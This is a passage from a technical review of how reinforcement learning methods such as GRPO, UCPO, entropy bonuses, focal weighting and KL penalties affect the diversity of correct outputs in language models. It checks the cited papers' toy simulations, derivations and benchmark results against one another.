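Even when the rare output is sampled, it usually loses probability. Suppose the group has six copies of the leader, one of the rare output and one wrong sample. Each correct sample has an advantage of 0.38, so the leader's logit rises six times as much as the rare output's. If the leader has a probability of 0.96 and the step size is 0.1, the rare output loses about 17% of its probability in that step. Its probability would rise relative to the leader's only if it appeared more often than the leader in the group.

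So the loss is close to permanent under GRPO, and the basic reason is the update rule rather than a shortage of samples. The weaker outputs also lose under the exact update, which takes account of every output at every step. With inverse probability scaling, the same draw would produce a large gain.

### A penalty for uneven division

The remedy that Lochab and colleagues propose is Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). It adds a penalty for dividing the correct mass unevenly:

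$$L=\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y\in C}\log\frac{1}{m\,q(y)}$$

The number of correct outputs is m, u is the even division that gives each of them 1/m, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 for an even division and 0.15 for 4:2:1, and it grows without limit as any correct output's share approaches zero. Both parts of L are at most zero, and both equal zero only when Z = 1 and the division is even, so that policy is the unique optimum for any positive τ.

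Swapping u and q in the penalty would give an objective that maximises the entropy of q. This objective has the same optimum but does little to raise the probability of rare correct outputs. When a correct output's share of the correct mass is 0.001, the entropy version pushes its logit up by about 0.007 per unit of τ, whereas the chosen version pushes it up by 0.33.

On a tabular policy, the gradient of L changes the logit of a correct output by

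$$\Delta z_i=\eta\Big[(1-\tau)\,q_i+\frac{\tau}{m}-\pi_i\Big]$$

so the log-ratio of two correct outputs changes by $\eta\,(1-\tau-Z)(q_1-q_2)$. The paper doesn't give this last expression, but it shows when the penalty works. While Z is below 1 − τ, the leader still pulls ahead, only more slowly than without the penalty. Above that point the leader loses ground. At the paper's default of τ = 0.2, the change comes at 80% accuracy.

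The algorithm for language models can't compute this gradient, so it changes GRPO's advantages instead. If a group has n correct samples, sample i gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/\pi(y_j)}$$

and its advantage becomes $nA^+w_i$, where $A^+$ is the usual advantage of a correct sample. The weights sum to 1, so the total advantage of the correct samples doesn't change. Rare samples get more of it and common ones less.

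Suppose four of a group's eight samples are wrong, three are copies of a correct output with probability 0.4, and one is a different correct output with probability 0.1. Under GRPO, each correct sample has an advantage of 1. Under UCPO with τ = 0.2, each copy of the common output has an advantage of 0.91 and the rare output has 1.26. The common output's logit then rises by 2.74η and the rare one's by 1.26η, so the gap between them still widens, by 1.49η compared with 2η under GRPO.

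With large groups, rescaling the advantages multiplies the expected drift between two correct outputs by 1 − τ. With small groups, it reduces the drift by less. The drift never changes sign, because GRPO's wrong samples keep pushing up likely correct outputs more than unlikely ones. Rescaling also differs from the objective in dead groups, such as those where all eight samples are correct. There $A^+$ is zero and the weights have nothing to redistribute, although the objective would be evening out the correct set at that stage.

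In the toy, UCPO kept the correct outputs nearly even, and their total probability stayed near 1 at every τ tested. This fits the objective's gradient, since the policy starts with most of its mass on correct outputs. Rescaled advantages at τ = 0.2 would only slow the collapse. The paper also plots the total update each correct output receives, and reports that UCPO makes these totals roughly equal. Equal totals would leave the logit differences unchanged, so they would preserve the starting division of probability among the correct outputs, as the natural gradient does, but would not even out a skewed one.

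### What an entropy bonus does

A simpler remedy is to reward the entropy of the whole policy. Lochab and colleagues state in a theorem that, for a small enough τ, the policy that maximises Z + τH gives wrong outputs no probability and divides the rest evenly among the correct ones. The second part is right, but the first is not. At the exact optimum described earlier, each output has a weight of $e^{R/\tau}$, so the 17 wrong outputs keep

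$$1-Z=\frac{17\,e^{-1/\tau}}{3+17\,e^{-1/\tau}}$$

This share shrinks quickly with τ, from 3.7% at τ = 0.2 to 0.03% at τ = 0.1, but it is never zero.

The proof goes wrong at a step that moves a small probability ε from wrong outputs to a correct one. Reward rises by ε, and the step relies on entropy falling by at most a fixed multiple of ε. But an output with probability p contributes −p log p to the entropy, a function whose slope is infinite at p = 0. Removing the last ε therefore lowers entropy by about ε log(1/ε), which is more than any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough, so keeping a little probability on every wrong output is always better than keeping none.

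The toy results match the formula. As the entropy coefficient rose, the probability of wrong outputs rose and Z fell, but the correct outputs stayed diverse. This contradicts Lochab and colleagues' own conclusion that an entropy bonus "cannot preserve diversity within the correct set". The bonus does reduce accuracy, but at τ = 0.1 the optimal policy loses only 0.03%.

The probability left on wrong outputs depends on how many of them there are. In this toy, τ must be less than about 0.16 to keep that probability below 1%. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can form about $e^{11{,}900}$ different texts. If the wrong texts outnumbered the correct ones by a factor of $e^{5{,}000}$, τ would have to be below 0.0002 for the same 1% limit.

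Shen (2025) makes this argument in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* with an upper bound on the reward a policy can lose. Part of the bound grows with the length of the response, the logarithm of the vocabulary size and the scarcity of optimal responses. The bound is very loose for the 20-output toy. At τ = 0.1 it allows a loss of 0.19, while the true loss is 0.0003. In Shen's toy with 100,000 outputs, however, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 outputs were optimal and didn't help when 5 or fewer were.

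### Results in language models

Lochab and colleagues then trained three language models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and τ = 0.2 for UCPO. They tested each model on five benchmarks with 64 attempts per problem. The last column of the table gives the number of problems solved at least once, out of 1,318, calculated from their pass@64 percentages.

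| Model | Method | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 41.8% | 74.8% | 1,124 |
| | Entropy bonus | 41.6% | 75.0% | 1,122 |
| | UCPO | 39.7% | 78.3% | 1,141 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 47.4% | 79.7% | 1,166 |
| | Entropy bonus | 48.0% | 81.7% | 1,169 |
| | UCPO | 47.6% | 83.3% | 1,179 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 34.1% | 68.4% | 1,068 |
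| | Entropy bonus | 31.4% | 69.0% | 1,069 |
| | UCPO | 33.9% | 73.2% | 1,094 |

UCPO's average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO's across three models. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, and two of the five, AIME24 and AIME25, have only 30 problems each. The largest gain on either of these, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24, comes from solving four more problems. Over all 1,318 problems, UCPO solved 17, 13 and 26 more than GRPO on the three models, a gain of 1 to 2 percentage points. The gains on all three models are some reassurance, but the paper gives only one figure per method and benchmark and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

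Several rival methods came close to UCPO's average pass@64, and the best one on each model trailed it by 0.2 to 0.8 points. The best rival on both 7-billion-parameter models was a method that adds an entropy-based term to the advantages, and on the smallest model it was one that rewards success across a set of attempts.

The toy's prediction about accuracy held fairly well for UCPO, whose pass@1 matched GRPO's on the two larger models and was 2 points lower on the smallest. It held less well for the entropy bonus, which should have lowered accuracy on every model but clearly lowered pass@1 only on Qwen2.5-7B, by 2.7 points.

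To test whether q became more even, which pass@64 can't show, Lochab and colleagues extracted the formulas from each correct response and measured what fraction of them appeared in no other correct response to the same problem. The average over the benchmarks was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.215 for UCPO and 0.154 with the entropy bonus, which lowered the score on three of the four benchmark groups. In the toy, by contrast, the bonus kept the correct outputs diverse.

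The measure is rough, because the same equation written in a different form counts as new. The score also tends to fall as a model produces more correct responses, because each formula then has more chances to appear elsewhere. But this effect could explain the entropy bonus's low score only if the bonus had produced more correct responses than GRPO, and its pass@1 gives little sign of that.

The entropy bonus may fail for reasons that a 20-output toy leaves out. *TRE* (2026) points to response length, because one bad token can ruin everything after it. If a bonus adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, only about 5% of 3,000-token responses avoid one.

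An entropy bonus can also raise entropy among wrong outputs rather than correct ones. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, describe two policies with the same accuracy and the same total entropy. One splits its probability on correct outputs 0.49 to 0.01 and its probability on wrong outputs evenly, and the other does the reverse. An entropy bonus is the same for both. In their experiments on language models, GRPO with an entropy bonus had high entropy but low coverage on mathematics benchmarks. The bonus works in the toy environment because a tabular policy can approach the exact optimum, where all correct outputs are equally likely. A language model stops far short of that optimum, so the entropy it gains may not be among correct solutions.

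UCPO is also sensitive to its coefficient, τ. On the smallest model, GRPO averaged 81.9% pass@64 over four benchmarks, while UCPO averaged 84.5% at τ = 0.2 and 80.9% at τ = 0.5. In the toy environment, a stronger penalty always improved the balance. Lochab and colleagues suggest that the inverse-probability weights become too noisy when τ is large, which is plausible given how the algorithm computes them for long texts.

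### What one output stands for

In the toy environment, the same output can appear three times in a group. Two long responses from a language model are almost never identical, so if each distinct text counted as its own output, almost every count would be 0 or 1, and almost no output could gain from being sampled repeatedly. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem by treating all solutions that use the same strategy as one cluster. This assumes that reinforcing one solution raises the probability of others in its cluster and has little effect on solutions outside it. That may well be roughly true, but the paper doesn't test it.

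The UCPO algorithm computes a weight for each response from the probability of that exact text, rather than working with clusters. For long texts, these probabilities differ enormously. If two correct responses of 1,000 tokens have average log-probabilities per token of −0.30 and −0.32, the second is about 500 million times less likely and gets practically all of the redistributed share. With four correct responses and τ = 0.2, the formula gives the least likely text an advantage of 1.6 times the usual value and each of the others 0.8 times. In practice, the method comes close to a bonus for the least likely correct text in each group.

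The least likely correct text can use the most common strategy. Suppose strategy A accounts for 80% of the probability of correct texts, spread over a million equally likely texts, and strategy B accounts for 20%, spread over ten. Each A text has a share of 0.0000008 and each B text has 0.02. The inverse-probability weights favour an A text over a B text by a factor of 25,000, which reinforces the dominant strategy.

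d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested UCPO on tasks where a program can tell the solutions apart. Their benchmark has five kinds of problem, including graph colouring and arithmetic puzzles, and its verifier reports which solution a response represents as well as whether it is correct. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct responses represent different solutions. After training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.004. UCPO raised the average by no more than 0.02, while GAPO, a method that reweights responses by how often their verified solution occurs in the group, raised it by 0.225.

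The UCPO runs used the untuned default setting of 0.2, so a better setting might have produced a larger gain. Still, the small gain fits the tabular calculation, which predicts that rescaling advantages at 0.2 would remove at most a fifth of the drift. GAPO's larger gain suggests that balancing solutions works better than balancing texts.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also found texts that repeated, because their tasks call for short answers. On the programming task, a group of eight responses contained 7.99 different strings on average before training and exactly one afterwards. At that point UCPO has nothing to rebalance, because every sample has the same probability.

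In the same experiments, more sampling did not bring lost solutions back, as the toy environment would suggest. Training for 50% longer raised the diversity score only from 0.004 to 0.013, and increasing the group size from 16 to 24 raised it only to 0.008. d'Aliberti and colleagues reached 0.372 by storing one example of each solution the model discovered and training on all the stored examples equally, so a solution kept receiving updates even when the model no longer produced it.

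One variant doesn't fit the toy environment. Storing only the first correct solution to each problem still gave a score of 0.218. On a tabular policy, repeatedly training on a single correct output would make the policy collapse onto that output faster. In the language model, it also preserved other solutions, which suggests an effect of shared parameters that a list of separate logits cannot reproduce.

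## A hundred thousand outputs and the effect of group size

A group of eight responses from a language model covers almost none of the responses the model could give. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied training under that condition in *BroRL*, using a tabular softmax policy over 128,000 outputs, 10,000 of them correct. They concluded that training should use hundreds of samples per prompt. Plyusov and colleagues reused this toy setup but also tracked which correct outputs kept their probability, and found the worst losses of probability at intermediate group sizes.

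One correct output, the anchor, starts with a higher logit than the rest:

| Outputs | Number | Starting logit | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor (correct) | 1 | 5 | 0.00047 | 0.05% |
| Other correct outputs | 9,999 | 3 | 0.000063 | 63.0% |
| Wrong outputs | 118,000 | 0 | 0.0000031 | 37.0% |

A correct sample earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. A group of eight contains about five correct samples on average. These are almost always different outputs, so the group misses about 9,995 of the 10,000 correct outputs.

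Plyusov and colleagues trained the policy for 1,000 steps at every power of two from N = 2 to N = 131,072, with four random seeds. They used a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the original. At the original rate, the policy's entropy was still above 4 after 1,000 steps, even with 65,536 samples per step, whereas a language model's entropy in this kind of training is typically below 1. The original simulation's optimiser, AdamW, moves a logit by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so at 0.001 the logits could move by only about 1 over the run, which left little room for collapse.

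### The argument for large groups

Liu and colleagues analyse a single update in which sampled outputs have their reward of +1 or −1 and unsampled outputs have reward 0. Let B, the batch reward, be the sum of $R_j\pi_j$ over the distinct outputs in the group. The logits change by

$$\Delta z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}\,\pi_i\,(R_i-B)$$

For an unsampled output this equals $-\eta\pi_iB/N$, so a positive batch reward pushes down every logit outside the group, including those of correct outputs. The resulting change in the correct mass is

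$$\Delta Z=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(1-B)(1-Z)S_C+(1+B)\,Z\,S_W+B\big(Z\,U_W-(1-Z)\,U_C\big)\Big]$$

where $S_C$ and $S_W$ are the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled correct and sampled wrong outputs, and $U_C$ and $U_W$ are the same sums over the unsampled ones. The first two terms are never negative. The third can be, and if a group happens to miss a very likely correct output, it can make Z fall.

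An output with probability π is missing from a group of N with probability $(1-\pi)^N$, so $U_C$ and $U_W$ shrink as N grows. Liu and colleagues infer that large groups make the third term harmless. Their simulations, with N between 4 and 51,200, were consistent with this. Larger groups raised Z faster and raised the probability of more of the correct outputs, and at the largest sizes no correct output lost probability.

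The inference leaves out the factor B, which grows with N because more outputs enter the sum. At the starting distribution above, the third term cancels a little under 60% of the gain from sampled correct outputs when N = 8, and about the same share when N = 512. The term disappears only with tens of thousands of samples. So the formula gives little reason to prefer 512 samples to 8 in this toy environment, and Z rises on average with either group size.

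### Updates that miss a rare solution

Plyusov and colleagues ask how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare set of correct outputs. Let τ be the total probability of that set. Each sample is then in the rare set (probability τ), elsewhere in the correct set (Z − τ), or wrong (1 − Z). All N samples miss the rare set with probability $(1-\tau)^N$. Some of those groups are dead, because every sample is correct, with probability $(Z-\tau)^N$, or every sample is wrong, with probability $(1-Z)^N$. Subtracting the dead groups gives

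$$P(\text{update that misses})=(1-\tau)^N-(Z-\tau)^N-(1-Z)^N$$

For Z = 0.5 and τ = 0.05:

| Group size N | Group produces an update | Group misses the rare set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 4 | 88% | 81% | 71% |
| 8 | 99% | 66% | 66% |
| 32 | 100% | 19% | 19% |

The last column peaks at 72% when N = 5. Small groups are often dead and large groups usually include the rare set, so the risk per step is highest for intermediate sizes.

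Small groups have this advantage only when the number of steps is equal. Ninety percent of the groups of two that produce an update miss the rare set. With 3,200 samples in total, groups of two would produce about 720 updates that miss it, groups of eight about 263, and groups of 32 about 19.

The formula also includes the misses but not the gains when the rare set appears. When steps are small, GRPO's expected update moves q along the same path at any group size, as derived earlier.

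### Retained positive mass

To measure what the correct outputs lose, Plyusov and colleagues define the retained positive mass after t steps:

$$M(t)=1-\frac{\sum_{y\in C}\max\big(0,\ \pi_0(y)-\pi_t(y)\big)}{\sum_{y\in C}\pi_0(y)}$$

The numerator adds up only the losses. If the probabilities of two correct outputs go from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.70 and 0.05, Z rises from 0.30 to 0.75, but M is 83% because the second output has lost 0.05 of the original 0.30. A value of 100% means that no correct output has lost probability, though the probability may still be divided unevenly among them.

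In the simulation, Z grew at every group size. M stayed high for the smallest groups, where Z grew slowly. M collapsed at intermediate sizes and was high again for the largest. The same pattern appeared at the original learning rate when training ran for 50,000 steps.

Only N = 131,072 kept M close to 100% throughout, and that is more samples per step than there are outputs in the list. An ordinary correct output starts with a probability of 0.000063, too low for a group of any practical size to sample it reliably. At the start, the probability of an update that misses it is 47% at N = 2, 97% at both N = 8 and N = 512, and below 0.1% only at N = 131,072.

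### What depends on the update rule

The rule that Liu and colleagues analyse lowers the logits of unsampled outputs when the batch reward is positive. GRPO's group-centred step leaves those logits unchanged, raises the logits of sampled correct outputs and lowers those of sampled wrong ones, so on a tabular policy Z cannot fall at any group size, even two. The harmful third term disappears, so this theoretical argument for large groups no longer applies. Larger groups still have less noise and are less often dead.

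Another result survives the change of rule. Plyusov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the correct outputs missing from a group can fall while Z rises. Call that total $\pi_U$. Under GRPO's step it changes by approximately

$$\Delta\pi_U\approx-\pi_U\sum_j\pi_j\,\Delta z_j$$

This is negative when the likelier samples in the group are correct, because the probability they gain comes from other outputs. Under the other rule, the direct push on unsampled logits adds to the loss, but each push is tiny at first. In a group of eight with five correct samples, B is about 0.0003, so the logit of an unsampled correct output falls by roughly 1/3000 as much as the logit of a sampled one rises.

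The miss formula, by contrast, applies only with centred rewards, since it assumes that a group with identical rewards produces no update. Under the analysed rule, a group of eight correct samples still raises the sampled logits and lowers all the others.

The simulations use another rule, which subtracts the group's mean reward and then multiplies each sample's result by that output's current probability. The pushes on unsampled logits then don't cancel, because an ordinary correct output is 20 times as likely as a wrong one. Likely outputs also benefit twice, once by appearing more often and again through the multiplication. With plain gradient steps, this would favour the leader more strongly than GRPO does.

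The high retention at very large N also needs an explanation other than accurate gradients. As N grows, GRPO with small steps approaches the path of the exact policy gradient, and that path collapses from this starting distribution. The anchor begins with 0.07% of the correct mass. When the exact equations are solved, its share rises to 78% at Z = 0.90 and 98% at Z = 0.99, while retained positive mass falls to 32% and then 3%. The simulation most likely ended differently because it used AdamW, which can even out the steps of likely and unlikely correct outputs. The claim by Liu and colleagues that enough samples let every correct output gain therefore does not hold in general for reinforcement learning with large groups.

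### Mazes with one accepted route

Plyusov and colleagues adapted the maze experiment from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). A small transformer with about 3 million parameters reads a 17-by-17 maze and writes a sequence of moves. Only one sequence, a shortest path, counts as correct. The model learned from example routes for 1,500 steps, then trained with reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps on a million mazes. The test used 256 other mazes.

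Under GRPO, pass@k at large k often dropped early in training and later recovered. By the end, 256 attempts solved hardly more mazes than one attempt. With groups of 16, pass@1 was 73.9% and pass@256 was 74.2%, a difference of less than one maze. The model solved most mazes either almost every time or almost never.

The model never trained on the test mazes, so every change in their success rates came through shared parameters. Collapse may still contribute where several solutions exist, but an explanation based on it requires evidence that collapse occurred and lowered Z on the problems the model stopped solving.

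The mazes also show no dip at intermediate group sizes, apart from a small decline at N = 64. Final pass@256 rose from 67.3% at N = 4 to 76.9% at N = 128.

### Group size in language models

Plyusov and colleagues saw such a dip when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks and three others covering instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions.

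| Training | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@256 | Other tasks pass@256 | Change on rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 0 |
| GRPO, N = 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% | 0.19 |
| GRPO, N = 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 59.7% | 0.44 |
| GRPO, N = 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 0.68 |
| GRPO, N = 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 55.7% | 0.66 |
| GRPO, N = 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 0.52 |

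For the last column, they collected 1,263 correct responses that the base model was unlikely to write, and measured how much their negative log-probability per token increased after training. Larger numbers mean the trained model was less likely to write them. The changes follow the same pattern as pass@256, with the largest drop in likelihood at N = 8.

Plyusov and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to the simulation. They say that the boundaries of its concentration zone depend on the starting distribution and are not quantitative predictions for language models. They attribute the high pass@256 at N = 2 to slow change, since many groups of two are dead. But the model trained with N = 2 still changed substantially. It achieved about 89% of the pass@1 gain that N = 32 produced, and its mathematics pass@256 was above the base model's.

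The evidence for the dip is also limited to one reported result per group size. The paper's significance tests resample responses from the trained models, so they do not account for variation between training runs. The learning rate was the same throughout, which makes it harder to separate the effect of group size from that of the total number of samples per update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) held that total fixed in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* and found similar accuracy curves for groups of 8 and 16. They did not test whether coverage at hundreds of attempts was also similar.

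Liu and colleagues tested large groups on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already trained for 3,000 steps. They continued training with either 16 samples for each of 512 prompts or 512 samples for each of 128 prompts. Training with 16 samples per prompt raised the mathematics score from 61.7% to 62.0% in 134 hours, while training with 512 raised it to 62.9% in 123 hours. The larger groups also led to better scores on programming and on a collection of reasoning tasks.

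These are all pass@1 scores, so they don't test the prediction about pass@k. The large-group runs also used eight times as many samples per step and a higher learning rate. They generated samples twice as fast on the same hardware, and 62% of their samples passed a filter that removes dead groups, compared with 41% for small groups. Any of these differences could explain a gain of about one point without the unsampled term. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two group sizes are too few to show the shape of the relationship.

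Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested group sizes from 8 to 2,048. The best size grew with the total sample budget, then levelled off. At larger budgets, groups of 512 did best on problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time. *SALT* (2026) likewise reports diminishing returns for GRPO as groups grow from 2 to 256 under a fixed sample budget.

Cheng and colleagues also worked out what a tabular softmax with a single problem would predict. After t updates with N samples each, the bound on the expected shortfall in reward has the form

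$$\frac{a}{Nt}+\frac{b}{t}$$

where a and b are constants. Doubling either N or t halves the first term, but only more updates reduce the second. For a fixed number of samples, the toy therefore favours small groups and many updates, the opposite of what they found in language models at large budgets.

They attribute the mismatch to interference between problems. At equal compute, groups of 8 left more training problems with near-zero success rates than groups of 128 did, even among problems the base model could often solve. In another test, they used 256 responses to calculate the advantages but trained on a random 64 of them. This did no better than ordinary groups of 64, so large groups helped mainly because the model learned from more responses, and the more precise baseline added little. Cheng and colleagues measured coverage with only four attempts, so their results neither confirm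 nor contradict the dip in pass@256.

### Focal weighting

Plyusov and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no additional samples. If c of a group's N samples are correct, they multiply all the group's advantages by

$$g=\Big(1-\frac{c}{N}\Big)^{\gamma}$$

With N = 8 and γ = 0.5, a group with one correct sample keeps 94% of its weight and a group with seven keeps 35%. The method is called F-GRPO, after focal loss, an image recognition technique that gives less weight to easy examples.

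On a single prompt, g scales the correct and wrong samples in a group equally, so it shrinks the expected GRPO step on a tabular policy without changing its direction. For small steps, the average path of q at each value of Z therefore stays the same. In the simulation, γ = 1 improved retained positive mass, most of all at intermediate group sizes, but the comparison was at equal numbers of steps, so slower training at high Z could account for some of the improvement.

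In a model with shared parameters, focal weighting also shifts influence from easy prompts to hard ones. This may be why it helped in the mazes, where there was no variety within each prompt to protect. Setting γ = 0.5 raised final pass@1 and pass@256 at every group size. At N = 128, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 93.6% and pass@256 from 76.9% to 96.5%.

On Qwen2.5-7B with N = 8, focal weighting raised mathematics pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the score that ordinary GRPO reached with four times as many samples. Plyusov and colleagues also tested focal weighting on two other language models and with two variants of GRPO. Mathematics pass@256 improved in all nine combinations, by 3.9 points on average, and average pass@1 never fell.

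Some evidence suggests that variety within prompts improved too. For each of 97 prompts, Plyusov and colleagues took the five correct responses that the base model was least likely to write and measured their share of the probability within a fixed pool of correct responses. That share was higher under F-GRPO than under GRPO on 77 of the prompts. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, also rated the mathematical strategies as more varied on all four benchmarks it scored, though two of these comparisons covered fewer than ten problems.

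They compared focal weighting with several alternatives, all at N = 8:

| Method | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@256 | Other tasks pass@1 | Other tasks pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
| Lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 37.8% | 69.5% | 18.7% | 59.9% |
| Penalty for drifting from the base model | 37.2% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 60.0% |
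| Extra reward for unlikely correct responses | 37.1% | 69.1% | 18.1% | 61.7% |
| DARO (rebalances difficulty levels) | 37.3% | 69.4% | 18.8% | 63.3% |
| Differential smoothing (adjusts rewards for correct and wrong responses) | 37.7% | 73.8% | 17.9% | 68.3% |
| Focal weighting | 38.6% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 63.3% |

The lower learning rate is the most informative control. Focal weighting reduces the average size of the advantages, so Plyusov and colleagues cut GRPO's learning rate to 68% of its usual value to match. This change alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that focal weighting gained in mathematics pass@256, but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points on the other tasks. Smaller steps could account for most of the mathematics gain, but the gain on other tasks seems to need the reweighting.

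The choice of checkpoint may also favour focal weighting. Plyusov and colleagues picked the GRPO checkpoint with the best mathematics pass@1, then the best F-GRPO checkpoint that had used no more compute than that one. Since pass@256 can fall late in training while pass@1 barely changes, stopping earlier could raise pass@256 even with the same method.

All seven alternatives to ordinary GRPO raised mathematics pass@256 by at least 5 points, which suggests that the N = 8 baseline was unusually easy to improve on. None reached the 75.0% that ordinary GRPO achieved with groups of two, a quarter as many samples per prompt. With groups of two, however, ordinary GRPO's pass@1 was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower than the alternatives'.

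## Small models trained with an exact KL penalty

In the group-of-eight comparison above, a penalty for drifting from the base model gave the second-highest mathematics pass@256. Researchers often add such a penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning. In a small model they can compute the penalty exactly, so they can see what it preserves and why training can still reduce variety.

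### What the penalty preserves

The penalty charges a policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before training. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

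where β sets the price of drifting. For a tabular policy, the best solution has an exact formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

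In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct output by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. The ratio between any two correct outputs therefore stays where it was, and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1/β. In the worked example from earlier, where three correct outputs start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the optimum is:

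| β | Z | Probabilities of the three correct outputs | Within-correct entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.700 | 0.400, 0.200, 0.100 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.494, 0.247, 0.123 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.540, 0.270, 0.135 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0.992 | 0.567, 0.283, 0.142 | 87% |

The division is 4:2:1 in every row, so the penalty neither evens out q nor collapses it. Without a penalty, the exact gradient had cut within-correct entropy to 19% by the time Z reached 0.98.

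GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ran a small simulation with two equally rewarded correct answers. One started 15 times as likely as the other, and the ratio was still 15 after training. Their title is too strong for this case, since training neither increased nor reduced variety. It fits better when rewards differ. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that started with the same probability.

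They also propose making all correct outputs equally likely by adding $\beta\log[\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ to the reward of each correct output y, where a is a likely correct output chosen as an anchor. The added term cancels the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the formula for the optimum.

The optimum describes where training would end, which can be far from where it stops. In the worked example, a policy with Z = 1 that keeps the 4:2:1 division has a KL of 0.36, and one that puts everything on the leader has a KL of 0.92. At β = 0.01, the difference is worth only 0.0056 of reward. The exact update is also slow to act on it:

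$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\Big[R_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}-J\Big]$$

The factor $\pi_i$ multiplies the penalty as well as the reward, so an output that has lost most of its probability recovers slowly. With β = 0.01, the most probable output is still increasing its lead when Z reaches 0.98, and within-correct entropy is down to about 20%. Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. This fairly describes what happens during training, but at the optimum any positive β preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs.

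### One network for 48 kinds of problem

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested KL penalties on a small neural network that, unlike a tabular policy, uses the same parameters for many prompts. Each prompt is a list of 64 numbers, made by adding random noise to the centre of one of 48 clusters. There are 200 possible actions, 12 of which are correct for each cluster.

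The network first learned to imitate a policy that gives the 12 correct actions a total probability of 0.10. Some of these actions are much more likely than others, and the imbalance is larger in some clusters. This pretrained network became both the reference policy and the starting point for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step used a random batch of 512 prompts and computed the expected reward and the penalty over all 200 actions, without sampling outputs.

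The paper's own method, Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL), comes from splitting the KL divergence into parts. With the reference policy placed first, a direction known as forward KL, the split is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\|Z)+Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{ref}}\|q)+(1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(w_{\text{ref}}\|w)$$

where w is the distribution within the wrong outputs, and the first term compares the chances of being correct and incorrect. An ordinary penalty therefore also charges the policy for becoming more accurate and for rearranging its wrong answers. In this toy, where $Z_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.10, the wrong answers get nine times the weight of the correct ones. CoKL keeps only $\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{ref}}\|q)$. Its optimum has Z = 1 and the starting division q for any positive β.

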